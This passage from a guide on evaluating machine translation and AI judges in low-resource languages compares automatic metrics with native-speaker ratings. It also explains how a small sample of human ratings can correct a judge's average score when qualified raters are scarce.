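For translation, a metric trained on human ratings in the relevant languages may be a better choice than an AI judge. *AfriScience-MT* (2026), which covers the translation of scientific texts into African languages, uses SSA-COMET as its main metric. SSA-COMET was trained on human ratings of translations in 14 African language pairs, and the paper describes it as rivaling much larger AI judges. The paper also reports chrF, which can help catch text in the wrong language variety.

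Older metrics need the same checks as judges, because their quality also varies by language.

| Study | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *VakyArth* (2026) | Four Indian languages | COMET had a rank correlation of 0.86 with native raters, ahead of two newer metrics |
| *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) | Spanish and Esperanto | COMET and MetricX did best, while BLEU was close to random when translating into Esperanto |
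| *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) | Hausa and Fongbe | Agreement with people varied greatly by language, and neural metrics were unreliable in both |

Human review is better when there is little enough material to read in full, or when the judge has failed its check. Arawjo sets the minimum squared correlation between the judge and the human raters at 0.2. Below that, the judge's scores add almost nothing to the human ones. People are also needed to check implied meaning, because *VakyArth* found that metrics tended to miss errors of this kind and recommends human judgment for them.

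### When raters are scarce

The main objection to these checks is that many languages have few qualified raters. With three raters per answer, 200 answers require 600 ratings, and 900 answers require 2,700. The raters might do more good by writing test questions or correcting a model's mistakes.

Kim proposes combining a few human ratings with many judge scores. The judge scores every answer, people rate a random sample, and the difference between the two in that sample is used to correct the judge's average. The table uses Kim's formula to show how many human ratings, combined with judge scores for 2,000 answers, give an average as precise as 200 human ratings alone.

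| Correlation between judge and raters | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | 65 |
| 0.63 | 125 |
| 0.40 | 171 |

The method saves the fewest ratings in languages where raters are hardest to find, because judges tend to be weak in those languages too. Mehrabi and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.40 for translations into African languages, and at that level the method saves only 29 ratings out of 200. The corrected average measures the overall quality of the system's answers, but it doesn't make any single verdict safe to rely on.

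Developers can also reuse the ratings, which is a stronger reply to the objection. Once native speakers have rated 200 answers, testing another judge on them costs only the calls to the model. Several developers could share one set, though they would need to add new answers occasionally, because newer models make different mistakes and may have been trained on the old answers.

If only one or two raters are available, having them check 50 answers is still enough to reveal a very poor judge or a large shift in scores. If no raters are available, a developer can still test the judge by swapping the order of answers and deliberately damaging good ones. A judge that passes those tests still hasn't been checked against human raters in that language, and any published score based on its verdicts should be labeled that way.
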